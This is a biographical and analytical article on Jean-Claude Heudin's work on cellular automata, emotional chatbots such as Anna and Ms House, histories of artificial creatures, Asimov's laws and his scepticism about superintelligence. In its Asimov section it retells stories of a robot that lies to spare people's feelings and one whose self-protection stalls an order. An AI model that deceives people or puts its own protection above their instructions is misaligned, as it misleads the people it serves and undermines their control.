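# Jean-Claude Heudin on artificial life, robots and superintelligence

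## Who is Jean-Claude Heudin, and what did he research?

Jean-Claude Heudin (born 1957) is a French researcher in artificial intelligence and artificial life. He has also written popular books on robots, artificial creatures and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks from examples. His views on AI are of interest because he spent about three decades building the kinds of systems he writes about, from processors for AI programs to talking characters with simulated moods.

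### From electronics to artificial life

Heudin worked for ten years in electronics and telecommunications before becoming professor and director of the research laboratory at the International Institute of Multimedia, according to the author's note on *Artificial Life* (2008), Odile Jacob's page for one of his popular books. The institute belongs to the Pôle Léonard de Vinci, a higher-education campus in La Défense, the business district west of Paris. He was publishing papers from there by 1996, and Rhizome's *On The Virtual Worlds 2000 Conference* lists him as the laboratory's director. By July 2015 he headed the institute itself, the Institut de l'Internet et du Multimédia, according to TimesLIVE's *Mona's in a mood again* (2015).

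His early publications concern hardware and software for running AI in real time, fast enough to control equipment as events happen. The bibliography page *Jean-Claude Heudin* lists a 1989 paper on embedded controllers, a 1991 operating system for onboard use and a 1993 microprocessor. In the mid-1990s he turned to artificial life, the study of life through programs, machines or chemical systems that recreate some of its processes, such as growth, reproduction and evolution. A researcher in this field writes a few simple rules, runs them and watches whether anything lifelike emerges, whereas a biologist usually starts with a living thing and takes it apart.

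### A second Game of Life

A cellular automaton is about the simplest setting for such an experiment. It is a grid of cells that all change state together, step by step, by a fixed rule that depends only on each cell and its neighbours. The famous example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and *Scientific American* introduced to the public in 1970. Every cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. Martin (1996), in *Conway's Game of Life*, explains that a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, any other live cell dies of solitude or overpopulation, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. The usual shorthand is B3/S23, for birth on 3 and survival on 2 or 3.

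Three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty grid alternate between a row and a column forever. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The empty cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they come alive, and the row becomes a column. At the second step, the same rules turn the column back into a row.

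Other small patterns travel. A "glider" changes shape but returns to its original form every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Streams of gliders can represent strings of binary digits, and mathematicians used them to prove that the Game of Life can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

In *A New Candidate Rule for the Game of Two-dimensional Life*, Heudin (1996) looked for another rule like Conway's, which most writers on the subject had concluded was unique. He borrowed two tests from Carter Bays, who had extended Life to three dimensions. A random "primordial soup" of live cells must settle down instead of spreading without limit, and a glider must appear spontaneously in such soups.

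The rule Heudin found, which he labelled "Life 1133", keeps Conway's condition for birth but changes the one for survival. A dead cell still needs exactly three live neighbours to come alive, but a live cell now survives with one or three, which is written B3/S13. A live cell with two live neighbours survives in Conway's game but dies under this rule, and as a result the row of three disappears in two steps. At the first step the two end cells survive, the middle one dies, and the cells above and below it come alive, which leaves four live cells around an empty centre. At the second step all four die because each has two live neighbours, and no new cells come alive because no empty cell has exactly three.

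This quick settling was typical. On a 64-by-64 grid with opposite edges joined and half the cells alive at the start, most runs settled before generation 50, while Conway's rule took more than 1,000 generations under the same conditions. The runs left small, symmetrical objects: a pair of adjacent cells that never changes, many oscillators with a period of two, and one with a period of ten that Heudin named the "alien clock". A glider appeared after ten random starting patterns. It moves at the same speed as Conway's, but along rows and columns instead of diagonals.

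The new rule therefore passed both tests, though only by observation, since Heudin ran many soups but did not prove that none could ever grow. It was harder to show that the rule can compute. Heudin showed that two gliders can annihilate each other when they meet, which is useful for building logic gates, and that a certain pair of oscillators survives while destroying any glider that would otherwise pass. A computer made of gliders also needs a "glider gun", a pattern that emits them at regular intervals, and he had not found one. Heudin thus refuted the claim that Conway's rule is unique by Bays's standard, but left the new rule's computing power as a conjecture.

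### The edge of chaos

The more general question behind the search was why a few rules produce such behaviour when most do not. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had sorted cellular automata into four classes: those that fade to a uniform state, those that settle into stable or repeating patterns, those that look chaotic, and "complex" ones with long-lived, travelling structures. Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life, proposed that the complex rules sit at the border between order and chaos, and that a single number, lambda, could help locate them.

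Lambda is easy to compute for Life-like rules. A cell and its eight neighbours can be alive or dead in 512 combinations, and lambda is the share of these that yield a live cell. That share is 140 of 512, or 0.273, for Conway's rule and 120 of 512, or 0.234, for Heudin's. The closeness of the two values is weak evidence for Langton's view, because Heudin also found orderly and chaotic rules with similar lambda values.

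Magnier, Lattaud and Heudin (1997) tested the idea more broadly in *Complexity Classes in the Two-dimensional Life Cellular Automata Subspace*. They ran all 1,296 rules in which the neighbour counts for birth form an unbroken range, as do those for survival. They watched the runs and sorted the rules into ten classes, instead of Wolfram's four, by how the live region grew and whether it became stable, cyclic or chaotic. Then they tried every starting pattern that fits in a four-by-five rectangle, about a million in all, and found 18 gliders.

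Some of the rules with gliders were poor candidates for computation because even a small pattern grows forever under them and overwhelms everything else. The rest lay close to the boundary between order and chaos, which the team counted as partial confirmation of Langton's hypothesis. Lambda did badly because chaotic rules did not cluster where it predicted, although it was a fair guide to growth. The rules were sorted by eye, and Magnier and colleagues asked for a quantitative check. The survey did not cover Heudin's own rule because its survival numbers, 1 and 3, leave a gap at 2. The family that permits gaps has 65,536 rules.

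The result is modest, but Heudin kept the idea behind it for the next twenty years. He thought that many simple parts together produce interesting behaviour when they are neither too regular nor too disorderly.

### Virtual Worlds

Heudin chaired the first international conference on virtual worlds, held in Paris on 1–3 July 1998. Rhizome's *Call for Papers* invited work on worlds that reflect parts of our own and on invented universes with their own "physical" laws and artificial life forms. About 150 people attended, including the artist Joseph Nechvatal. His *Review of VIRTUAL WORLDS 98* reports that Heudin argued in his opening talk that virtual reality and artificial life had developed in parallel without contact, and that the conference should join them.

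Virtual reality offered convincing scenery but lacked the populations of artificial life, which tended to look like coloured squares. Kiel remarks in *Virtual Worlds*, a review of Heudin's 1999 edited book of the same name, that such abstractness puzzles newcomers to agent-based modelling, a related method. The book appeared in a series of the New England Complex Systems Institute, and a second conference followed on 5–7 July 2000.

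The contributors came from both sides, and from the arts. A book-review page at the University of York, also headed *Jean-Claude Heudin*, lists the chapters. The biologist Thomas Ray, known for Tierra, a system in which programs use processor time as "energy" and memory as raw material, wrote on an evolutionary approach to synthetic biology. Jeffrey Ventrella covered animated artificial life, Nadia Magnenat-Thalmann and Laurent Moccozet covered virtual humans on stage, and Bruce Damer and colleagues covered the inhabited online worlds of the day. Other chapters covered a virtual Great Barrier Reef and simulated soccer. Yaneer Bar-Yam wrote on complex systems, the study of systems whose behaviour is hard to infer from their parts.

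### Characters that talk

From about 2004, Heudin applied the same thinking to conversational agents, programs that talk with people, sometimes through an animated character. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote their forerunner, Eliza, at MIT in the 1960s. It mimicked a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. In *Evolutionary virtual agent* (2004), Heudin presented a character for mobile devices with a 3D face, a simulated metabolism and a "digital DNA". Like an animator, he wanted the character to be believable rather than a strict copy of a human being.

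A version of this agent, EVA for short, was exhibited to the public for two weeks in March 2007 as an "Oracle", with its animated face projected onto a sculpture. In *Evolutionary Virtual Agent at an Exhibition*, Heudin (2008) explains that the program looked for keywords in the visitor's sentence and assigned them to a category, so that "hello" and "hi" both counted as greetings. A rule for that category then picked a ready-made reply or a template to fill in, and could also trigger a facial expression. Eighty rules were enough for the whole exhibition. They were arranged in layers, from tricks and bad language at the bottom, through emotion and identity, to the character's backstory and role.

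Hundreds of visitors talked to the Oracle, and a good part of what they typed was nonsense, insults or sexual remarks. Heudin thought this was a ritual in which people reassure themselves that they are superior to the machine before any real conversation can begin. He also concluded that much of the creature's intelligence "remains in the observer's interpretation of the answers", so he preferred open, suggestive replies to precise ones. This admission should affect how one interprets the later user tests.

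Heudin soon began combining several personalities in one agent. *A Schizophrenic Approach for Intelligent Conversational Agents* (2011) describes Ms House, a sarcastic virtual psychoanalyst made up of twelve small programs. They included an Eliza, a program that spoke in adapted lines from the television doctor Gregory House, one that gave IQ tests and one that "knew" it was artificial. (Heudin used "schizophrenic" as a metaphor and noted that it is not the medical term for multiple personalities.) Ten of the programs could propose weighted replies, one kept a log of the conversation, and one picked a reply at random, favouring those with heavier weights. Because the weights were fixed and did not adjust to the conversation, Ms House sometimes wandered off topic.

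In his blog page *The Media Equation and Artificial Creatures* (jcheudin, 2011), Heudin linked Ms House directly to his cellular automata. He presented her alongside a generalised Game of Life and Lifedrop, his virtual world of evolving species, as three cases of behaviour emerging at the edge of order and chaos. A character that repeats itself is too orderly, one that answers at random is too chaotic, and a believable one falls in between. This is a sensible guide to design, but as a scientific claim it is still an analogy, because Heudin did not measure order or chaos in conversation the way he and his colleagues had tried to for grids of cells.

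### An engine for moods

To remedy the wandering, Heudin gave the character an emotional state that influenced its choice of reply. He had first built the emotion engine for the Living Mona Lisa, a character that does not speak. The artist Florent Aziosmanoff came up with the idea for the work, an animated, full-scale reproduction of the painting that reacts to the people in front of it.

Heudin's *A Connexionist Model for Emotions in Digital Agents* (2016) describes how the emotion engine of his digital Mona Lisa works. A Kinect sensor, which can track up to six people, supplies 13 variables, such as spectators' positions, movements and facial expressions. The engine converts these into small rises in three numbers between 0 and 1, which Heudin named after the brain chemicals dopamine, norepinephrine and serotonin. The three numbers locate a point in a cube devised by the researcher Hugo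 Lövheim, who assigned a basic emotion, such as joy, fear or anger, to each of its eight corners. Fifty times a second, the engine updates the point, measures its distance to each corner, and selects an emotion and an intensity for the face to show. It also determines whether the eyes follow or avoid the main spectator. When nothing happens, the point drifts back to a resting position set by the character's personality. Heudin gave Mona Lisa high conscientiousness (0.8) and very low neuroticism (0.1).

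Naming the three axes after chemicals doesn't change the arithmetic. EVA had used pleasure, arousal and dominance instead. The public saw the portrait at the Futur en Seine exhibition in June 2015. Heudin reported that its "presence" impressed everyone who interacted with it, but he gave no measurements.

The talking version came in 2017, under the name Anna. Heudin, in *Emotion Selection in a Multi-Personality Conversational Agent*, used twelve personalities, including Insulting, Funny, Oracle, Neutral and one modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each has a fixed point in the emotion cube. The user's sentence goes to all twelve, any of which may answer or stay silent, and also to the emotion engine, which updates Anna's mood. Every agent that has answered then receives a weight:

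weight = 1 − d/√3

Here d is the straight-line distance between the agent's point and Anna's current state, and √3 is the longest possible distance inside the cube. An agent's chance of speaking is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents with something to say.

At rest, Anna's state is at the centre of the cube, where the Neutral agent sits, so Neutral has a weight of 1. The Insulting agent, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), has a weight of 0.6. If all twelve agents offered a reply, Neutral's would win about 11 percent of the time and Insulting's about 6 percent. An unweighted lottery would give each about 8 percent. A strong mood has a larger effect. When Anna's state is at the Insulting agent's point, that agent has five times the weight of the one furthest away. But in a calm conversation the emotion engine changes the odds only slightly, and much must depend on which agents don't offer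 a reply.

Heudin had 30 university students chat in writing with both Anna and Apple's assistant Siri, in random order. Of these students, 28 found Anna human-like and 21 found Siri human-like. Twenty-five said Anna had tried to make the conversation more interesting, compared with 13 for Siri, and 23 said Anna had shown emotion at appropriate moments, compared with 12 for Siri. Twenty-one thought Anna was the better agent overall. Students called Anna fun and sometimes rude. It could also give irrelevant replies. When one user asked what an artificial intelligence is, Anna asked whether the user had lost faith.

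These scores favour Anna, but they are weak evidence about the emotion engine. The students knew which system was which, and Siri's makers had designed it to carry out tasks rather than to amuse, while Anna had jokes and a television scriptwriter's insults to draw on. In a longer version of the paper in 2018, Heudin added a fairer opponent, a chatbot made from the Neutral agent alone, and Anna still scored higher. He acknowledged there that 30 people provide only an indication. Neither paper compares Anna with a version that has the same twelve personalities but a plain lottery, which would isolate the engine's effect.

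### Hand-built agents and language models

Heudin described the framework behind Anna and the Mona Lisa as a neural network, a term that can mislead a reader today. In the Mona Lisa's engine, nearly all the "neurons" performed functions that a programmer had written, and only the part that combined the input signals learned from examples. A present-day language model is a neural network that acquires its abilities by training on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it composes a new reply to almost any sentence, including ones that nobody foresaw. People had written the rules and most of the words for Heudin's agents, and when these didn't cover a sentence, the agent had to change the subject or make a joke.

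Researchers still use the idea of a committee of personalities, but with newer techniques. In *Project Riley* (2025), language models play five emotions: anger, joy, sadness, fear and disgust. Each drafts an answer to the user, comments on the others' drafts, and then revises its own. The five then vote, and a last stage combines the results into one reply. Heudin's personalities used stored lines, which they could not revise in response to one another, so his selector had to choose a single reply and discard the rest. But his systems were easy to inspect. When Anna gave a foolish answer, Heudin could look for the fault in either the agent that had supplied the line or the draw that had picked it.

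## What do his books say about artificial creatures and the fear of robots?

Heudin's popular books place characters like Anna in a long history of "artificial creatures", his term for made beings of every kind, real or imagined, from automata and robots to characters in virtual worlds. *Les créatures artificielles* (2007) tells that history in nearly 500 pages. It covers more than two thousand years, according to the summary in the French defence ministry's library catalogue. (Odile Jacob dates the book January 2008 and lists it in English as *Artificial Life*.) A 2009 book presents the same creatures in pictures. In another, Heudin discusses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and whether people should fear robots.

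### From the Golem to virtual worlds

According to its publisher, Odile Jacob, the first part of *Les créatures artificielles* runs from Palaeolithic paintings to the early 1980s. Many of its creatures are legendary or fictional. The Golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a rabbi animates with sacred words, and in the best-known version it protects the Jews of Prague. In Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's 1886 novel *L'Ève future*, a fictional Thomas Edison builds an android to replace the woman who has disappointed a young lord.

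Other creatures were real machines, such as the jacquemarts that strike the hours on clock towers and, later, the automata of the Enlightenment. Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck of 1739 flapped its wings, ate grain and seemed to digest it, although Vaucanson had hidden the droppings inside beforehand. Karel Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech for forced labour and used it in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers revolt and kill almost everyone.

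The first part ends with the decline of traditional AI, whose programs reasoned with symbols and hand-written rules. The second begins with computer networks and cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction about hackers and life online. According to Odile Jacob's summary, artificial life had moved mainly into cyberspace, virtual reality and video games by the 2000s, and owed much to the entertainment industry. Heudin had already promoted combining these fields at his 1998 conference.

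The third part concerns the long term. One possible future is the cyborg, a hybrid of organic and cybernetic parts. In *Demain tous cyborgs ?*, Heudin (2012) discusses the idea that humans will evolve in this direction, and contrasts his view with the popular image of a robot-like being made of metal.

The Golem, the jacquemart and Agent Smith, the rogue program in *The Matrix*, share a place in people's imagination, but none was developed from another. Their history can show that an old wish and an old fear accompany new machines, though an engineer can learn little from it about how any of those machines will behave.

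### Can people make something truly alive?

Odile Jacob's description raises the question of whether humans can create artefacts that are truly alive, and the catalogue summary ends with a similar question. Neither gives Heudin's answer, and much depends on how life is defined. Some researchers in artificial life hold that life is a form of organisation that could exist in any material. By that standard, the programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra have a fair claim to being alive, since they copied themselves with occasional errors and the more efficient versions spread. Computer viruses, which the catalogue summary includes in the history, also copy themselves and spread, but their claim is weaker because most change only when a person rewrites them. NASA's working definition excludes both because it requires a chemical system.

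*Merlusse et le Platane chez les robots*, published in June 2023 by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group that campaigns against industrial technology, is a hostile account of a visit to "Ex Machina", an exhibition in Marseille. Heudin curated the exhibition with Marc Atallah, a specialist in science fiction. The two pseudonymous visitors distinguish humans from machines by their origin, since humans come from the union of two beings of flesh, whereas people manufacture machines according to a plan. This test is clear, but it has the odd result that a bacterium that chemists had assembled from a plan would count as a machine even if it fed, grew and divided.

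Heudin's own characters never depended on the answer, since a character can be believable without being alive.

### Pygmalion's dream

In Ovid's version of the myth, the sculptor Pygmalion is disgusted with the women around him and carves one out of ivory. He falls in love with the statue, brings it presents and finally prays to Venus for a wife like it. When he goes home and kisses the statue, it grows warm. (Ovid left her nameless, and "Galatea" is a later addition.)

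The French subtitle of Heudin's *Robots and Avatars* (2009) means "Pygmalion's dream". The publisher's description lists living statues, automata, robots, cyborgs, clones and avatars as successors to Pygmalion's statue Galatea, with examples from the film *Metropolis* to the video-game heroine Lara Croft and Sony's robot dog Aibo. The myth supports the claim that people have tried to create life since the earliest times, and on this view technology gives them new ways to pursue an existing wish.

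The Pygmalion story fits companion robots and talking characters well, because Pygmalion wants someone who will respond to him and wants to design her himself. It fits other machines badly, and it isn't needed at all to explain a welding robot. In *Les robots*, a text for schools, Guillot gives more varied reasons for imitating living things, including testing mathematical knowledge, physical mechanisms or biological principles, and having fun.

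The myth also leaves out the discomfort that a humanlike machine can cause. The Marseille exhibition included the "uncanny valley", the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori's proposal that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until a nearly perfect copy repels them. Pièces et main d'œuvre doubted this, remarking that they had heard of no staff revolt at NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company run by an AI with a female appearance. But employees have good reasons to keep quiet about whoever runs their company, so their silence is weak evidence against Mori.

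The exhibition ended with a film in which a man meditates with Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics. Sophia loses its script and falls silent, and the man stares at its face until he nods off. The robot starts up again after nine minutes. As with Heudin's Oracle, much of the effect comes from the observer's interpretation, though here the result is rather comic.

### The three laws and a robot that goes in circles

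Pygmalion's story ends happily, but many others do not. Dolbeau-Bandin (2022) observes in *La culture des robots* that in older tales such as *Frankenstein* and *Pinocchio*, one man makes the creature with his own hands and it often escapes him. Asimov called the resulting dread of artificial beings the "Frankenstein complex". He preferred to write about robots whose makers had given them safeguards.

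Wikipedia's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2007) traces the laws to Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. A robot would therefore refuse an order to hit someone but obey an order to walk into a furnace.

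"Runaround" is about a conflict between the laws. Two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. The manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the robot was expensive. There is a chemical hazard near the pool, and Speedy circles the pool for hours without fetching the selenium or coming back.

Speedy behaves this way because Asimov's robots treat the laws more like forces of varying strength than a strict ranking. Under a strict ranking, an order would always beat self-protection, and Speedy would go in. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 20 divided by its distance in metres. At 20 metres the push is only 1, so Speedy advances. At 5 metres it is 4, so Speedy retreats. At 10 metres the two forces cancel out, and Speedy circles the pool. Doubling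 the strength of the order would only shrink the circle to 5 metres. In the story, one of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat, which triggers the First Law and makes Speedy rescue him.

In "Liar!" (1941), the difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. A robot that can read minds discovers that the truth would hurt people's feelings, so it tells them what they want to hear. They suffer more when they find out. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin then shows the robot that it will hurt them whether it speaks or stays silent, and it breaks down.

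### Could engineers build the laws into a real machine?

Neither the publisher's descriptions nor the exhibition texts give Heudin's view on this, but his own Anna is a good test case. To add the First Law, a programmer would have to remove every harmful reply before Anna picks one by weighted lottery. A list of forbidden words, though simple to write, would not reliably identify those replies, because a rude line that amuses one user could wound another, and Anna's only information about the user is the typed sentence.

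The clause about doing nothing is even harder. If a user mentions despair in the middle of a joke, replying with another joke might fail to prevent harm, and Anna has no way to detect that.

A current language model would recognise many more of these cases, but its designers would still have to decide whether a painful truth counts as harm and how much risk justifies disobeying an order. Designers of factory robots avoid most of these decisions because programmers can list the situations the robot will meet, whereas a home robot will meet situations that nobody listed. In a factory, "do no harm" may mean little more than stopping when somebody enters the work area, a rule that engineers can build and test.

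### Does a long history of fear make the fear unfounded?

Asimov answered the fear of robots with better engineering. In its description of *Les créatures artificielles*, the publisher Odile Jacob hints that people might outgrow the fear. It notes that children now train "dogs" and play "football" on their screens, and asks whether the warnings against playing God are out of date and whether people should lose their fear of artificial life. These questions come from a sales page and are a poor guide to how far Heudin himself would go, though the reasoning behind them is common.

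Guillot recounts a legend in which Thomas Aquinas, frightened by an android that Albertus Magnus had built, smashes it. If people told such stories centuries before any machine could threaten them, some of today's fear may be a habit. That would explain the fear without showing that it is mistaken. If people would be equally frightened whether robots were safe or dangerous, their fear would not be evidence either way, and someone who had put the chance of danger at 10 percent would have no reason to change that estimate. Revising it would require looking at what the machines can do, how they fail and who controls them.

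A report on images of robots by Grand Lyon, the Lyon metropolitan authority, argues that fiction lets people anticipate ethical questions. In the story "Runaround", two reasonable instructions combine badly, and an engineer can check whether a real machine could fail in the same way.

Pièces et main d'œuvre attacks a related argument, that our ancestors resisted new machines and then got used to them, so our own fears will fade with a little education. The group sees this argument in the exhibition's smooth progression from steam cranes to robots and AI. It responds with Bertrand Russell's turkey (a chicken in Russell's original), which comes running for its grain on 24 December, as on every other day, and has its head cut off. The group adds that change can pass a threshold or end in irreversible disaster.

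The turkey example is a good reply to anyone who infers future safety from past comfort. It doesn't show that robots are dangerous, because the turkey is right to expect food on most mornings. To show that they are, the group would need evidence about robots in particular, and the harms they cite are mostly those of the electronics industry, such as child labour in Congolese mines. But their objection exposes a weakness in the argument from habit. People can stop fearing something that remains dangerous, just as they got used to cars, which still kill more than a million people a year.

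The curators took at least one fear seriously in the exhibition texts, that robots will replace people. As Pièces et main d'œuvre quote them, they recommended lifelong training to anticipate and accompany the change, and noted that companies were adopting ethical and responsible strategies. According to the brochure, robots might lead us to ask whether we too have come to carry out a programme blindly. Heudin and Atallah curated the exhibition together, so one can't tell which of these ideas are Heudin's. Training is also only a partial answer, because it does less for workers whose next job a machine can also do than for those whose jobs change.

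When Heudin came to lecture on whether a machine can be creative and feel emotions, activists from the group interrupted to ask whether the children in the mines had emotions, and whether he was a robot. He calmly told them to stay because the answers were in the lecture, but the presenter pressed them to leave before it began.

*Le Complexe de Frankenstein Revisité*, a short French paper, also starts from the three laws but reaches a firmer conclusion. It finds the fear of digital dangers justified on scientific and technical grounds, and argues that the core of the problem is how people use the technology. This fear differs from the one in *Frankenstein*, and Asimov's laws offer less protection against it. Suppose a clerk orders a machine to copy some medical records. The copying injures nobody, so the machine obeys. Weeks later, an employer uses the records to turn away sick applicants.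 The machine could have followed all three laws as far as it could tell. Protecting the applicants would have required a rule that bound the clerk and the employer.

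## What does he say about superintelligence, the singularity and AI risk?

The machines in Heudin's histories frighten people by rebelling or by replacing someone. A newer fear is of superintelligence, which Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, defines as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. The closest Heudin comes to a verdict on it is one word, "jamais" ("never"), which he gave to the French parliament in 2017.

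### Six levels of AI

OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, heard Heudin and nearly thirty other speakers on 19 January 2017. The transcript is in the annexes to de Ganay and Gillot's report for the office, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017). Other speakers used the usual distinction between weak AI, which performs particular tasks, and strong AI, which would have something like a human mind. Heudin found this a little thin and proposed six levels.

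| Level | What the AI can do | Heudin's comment in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worse than humans at specific tasks | Most current systems, including speech recognition |
| 2 | Equal to humans at specific tasks | None |
| 3 | Better than most humans at specific tasks | The stage AI has reached, with AlphaGo |
| 4 | Better than every human at specific tasks | The start of utopia |
| 5 | Better than humans at most tasks | Not any time soon, "far from it" |
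| 6 | "Ultimate" AI, a dystopia or a utopia | Never |

He did not define "ultimate" AI, but superintelligence in Brundage's sense goes well beyond level five, so his "never" presumably covers it. At the hearing, he gave no reason for saying "never".

The scale was already out of date at level four. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost to a computer in 1997, and by 2017 no human had a realistic chance of beating the best chess programs. AlphaGo, the Go program that Heudin put at level three, beat the world's top-ranked player four months after the hearing.

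Level five is harder to judge because it depends on which tasks one counts. The entrepreneur Jean-Christophe Baillie told the same hearing that cleaners solve problems that robots cannot solve at all, so the level is much harder to reach if manual work counts than if only computer work does. Heudin did not say which tasks he meant, so his "far from it" is hard to test.

Heudin's "never" is a forecast that a single counterexample could refute but no amount of waiting could confirm. No statement by him on superintelligence from 2022 or later was found, so it is unclear whether he still holds this view.

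### How a network learns

Heudin told parliament that AI had been in a "torrid summer" since 2013 thanks to deep learning, which he called the visible tip of a much larger iceberg. He said that before then a neural network recognised a cat in a picture only about half the time, while the best systems now came close to 100 percent.

He gave three causes. A Canadian team had found, partly by luck, how to set the initial connection strengths in networks with many layers. The large internet companies had collected enormous amounts of data. And graphics processors supplied the computing power. As a result, programmers with enough examples no longer had to build a model of a problem by hand.

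Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure, liked the talk but rejected the first cause. He said that nobody had discovered in 2013 how to initialise networks, and that researchers had simply used more data and computing power. Heudin replied that they could discuss it. Ponce had the stronger argument, because Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had published its initialisation method in 2006 and did not use it in the network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012.

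Heudin also wrote *Comprendre le deep learning*, a 188-page introduction to neural networks for general readers. According to the publisher's description, it reduces the calculations to simple operations and teaches through examples. The basic operation is simple. Turcotte explains in a French-language university course that a network learns by adjusting the weights of its connections according to its errors.

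Suppose a network with a single connection has to learn the price of apples, which cost 3 euros a kilo. Its weight starts at 1, so for 2 kilos it predicts 2 euros. The true price is 6 euros and the error is therefore 4. A common rule multiplies the error by the input and by a small "learning rate", here 0.1, and adds the result to the weight:

new weight = 1 + 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 1.8

The network now predicts 3.60 euros. A second correction raises the weight to 2.28 and the prediction to 4.56 euros, and with more corrections the weight approaches 3, although nobody entered the price per kilo into the network. The principle is the same for a deep network, which may have billions of weights in many layers, but the training program has to work out how much each weight contributed to the error.

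Another of his books has the more alarming title *Intelligence artificielle: manuel de survie* ("survival manual"). In front of parliament, he took less dramatic dangers seriously: a badly informed public, universities that hardly taught AI, and burdens on French companies. He called ethical reflection "absolutely indispensable" without saying what it should cover. He did not discuss accidents, criminal use or the loss of human control.

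### The complexity barrier

Heudin gave a reason for his scepticism in an earlier blog post, *Vallée de l'étrange et barrière de complexité* (2012). The post discusses Mori's uncanny valley, where any small flaw can spoil the whole effect. Heudin thought the valley corresponds to a "complexity barrier" with two causes. People still understand complex phenomena poorly, and their technologies cannot yet produce anything of the same order of complexity as a living being. Engineers can simulate a living being very cleverly, he wrote, but making one is out of reach, "no offense to the supporters of the impending technological singularity".

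The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The writer Vernor Vinge set out the idea in 1993, and Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 bestseller. *Silicon Valley* (2010) lists Vinge's possible routes to it: computers become more intelligent than people, a network of computers "wakes up", or people connect themselves to computers or alter the biology of their brains. The resulting superintelligence would invent all later machines, so it would be the last one that humans invent.

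Heudin's barrier is a better argument against artificial people than against superintelligence. An android has to resemble a living being in many details, but a superintelligence only has to solve problems, and it may do so in a way that no brain does. The human brain is not an obvious upper limit either. Pocketmags' *Why we should be concerned about artificial superintelligence* points out that it evolved to fit through the birth canal and to save calories, and a digital mind could be far larger and faster. This doesn't prove that anyone can build one, but "too complex for us to copy" and "impossible to surpass" are separate claims, and Heudin argued only for the first.

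Deep learning has also weakened one of the two arguments for the barrier, that poor understanding holds engineers back. Engineers obtained excellent results by training neural networks on examples, although Ponce told the same hearing that there was no theoretical explanation of why the networks worked so well. Heudin himself had just described this change to training on examples.

In 2012 Heudin wrote that present technologies could not *yet* cross the barrier. Five years later he said "never" about the ultimate AI, but a barrier that consists of present ignorance and present tools does not justify that stronger claim.

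### Cyborgs and digital immortality

Heudin did see a way around the barrier. Instead of building up from dead matter, people could use biotechnology and nanotechnology to modify living beings. He hoped that a few ethical guardrails would keep them from falling into the "valley of monsters", and ended by asking whether we will all be cyborgs tomorrow. The proposal is slightly awkward for a critic of the singularity, because altering human biology is one of Vinge's routes to it. But the singularity Heudin rejected in the post was an *imminent* one brought about by machines.

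The proposal also brings him close to transhumanism, a movement that seeks to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond present limits. He was more cautious than its enthusiasts. CNRS Le journal's *Transhumanisme* takes a similar position. It does not reject brain implants, gene therapy or bionic limbs out of hand, but says readers should separate real advances from extravagant promises.

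The most extravagant promise is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, where it would survive the body. Heudin's book *Immortalité numérique* ("digital immortality") takes its title from this kind of hope. He does not assess uploading in his blog post or his testimony. But his complexity barrier is a stronger objection to uploading than to superintelligence, because an upload would have to reproduce one particular brain closely enough to preserve its memories and character. Even a perfect copy might not allow the person to survive. If the scan left the original alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would still die.

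Kurzweil based his argument for the singularity on the exponential growth of technology. At the hearing, Heudin also said he was "very reserved" whenever anybody spoke of exponentials. (The transcript attributes the remark to "Jean-Christophe Heudin", apparently a mix-up with Jean-Christophe Baillie, who had spoken before him.) He preferred the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's picture of evolution, "punctuated equilibria", in which long periods of trial and error alternate with sudden advances.

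This is a sound criticism of smooth curves, and the history of neural networks fits it well. But sudden advances are hard to foresee, so a forecaster should be less sure of "never" as well as of any date. Bengio, in *Superintelligence*, holds that the best AI researchers cannot seriously make predictions such as "AI could surpass the human brain by 2029". Revista IDEES's *The technological singularity and the transhumanist dream* nevertheless reports two surveys, from 2016 and 2018, in which most experts thought that AI could match human intelligence, most likely between 2040 and 2080. Those answers are only opinions, but they show that Heudin's "never" was not the settled view of his profession, at least about human-level AI, the step just before superintelligence.

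### Creative machines that feel nothing

In April 2019 Heudin gave a talk at the French bank Société Générale on whether a machine can be creative and feel emotion. He said that it can be creative. According to the bank's *In search of Proustian AI*, he said that creativity "is not a magical, innate phenomenon". He argued that artists have always drawn inspiration from nature, and that a programmer can write algorithms that reproduce the methods that help people to be more creative.

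One objection is that an artist also has to recognise which results are worth keeping, and a program that produces ten thousand melodies leaves that hard part to the listener. But programs can learn to judge from examples, so the objection shows only that the task is harder than Heudin suggested. His view that creativity is a set of methods a computer can run is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will never reach the human level. People often name creativity as the one thing machines will always lack, so if a computer can be creative, it is hard to see which other ability would keep AI below that level for good.

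Feeling might be his answer. Asked whether a machine feels, he said "I don't think so", though he called the question philosophical. A machine can express emotions and recognise them in others, as his own characters tried to do, but it cannot feel pain, which he considered fundamental to much of what people do. (The article closes with a questionnaire that he answered in the voice of a machine. It is a game and no guide to his opinions.)

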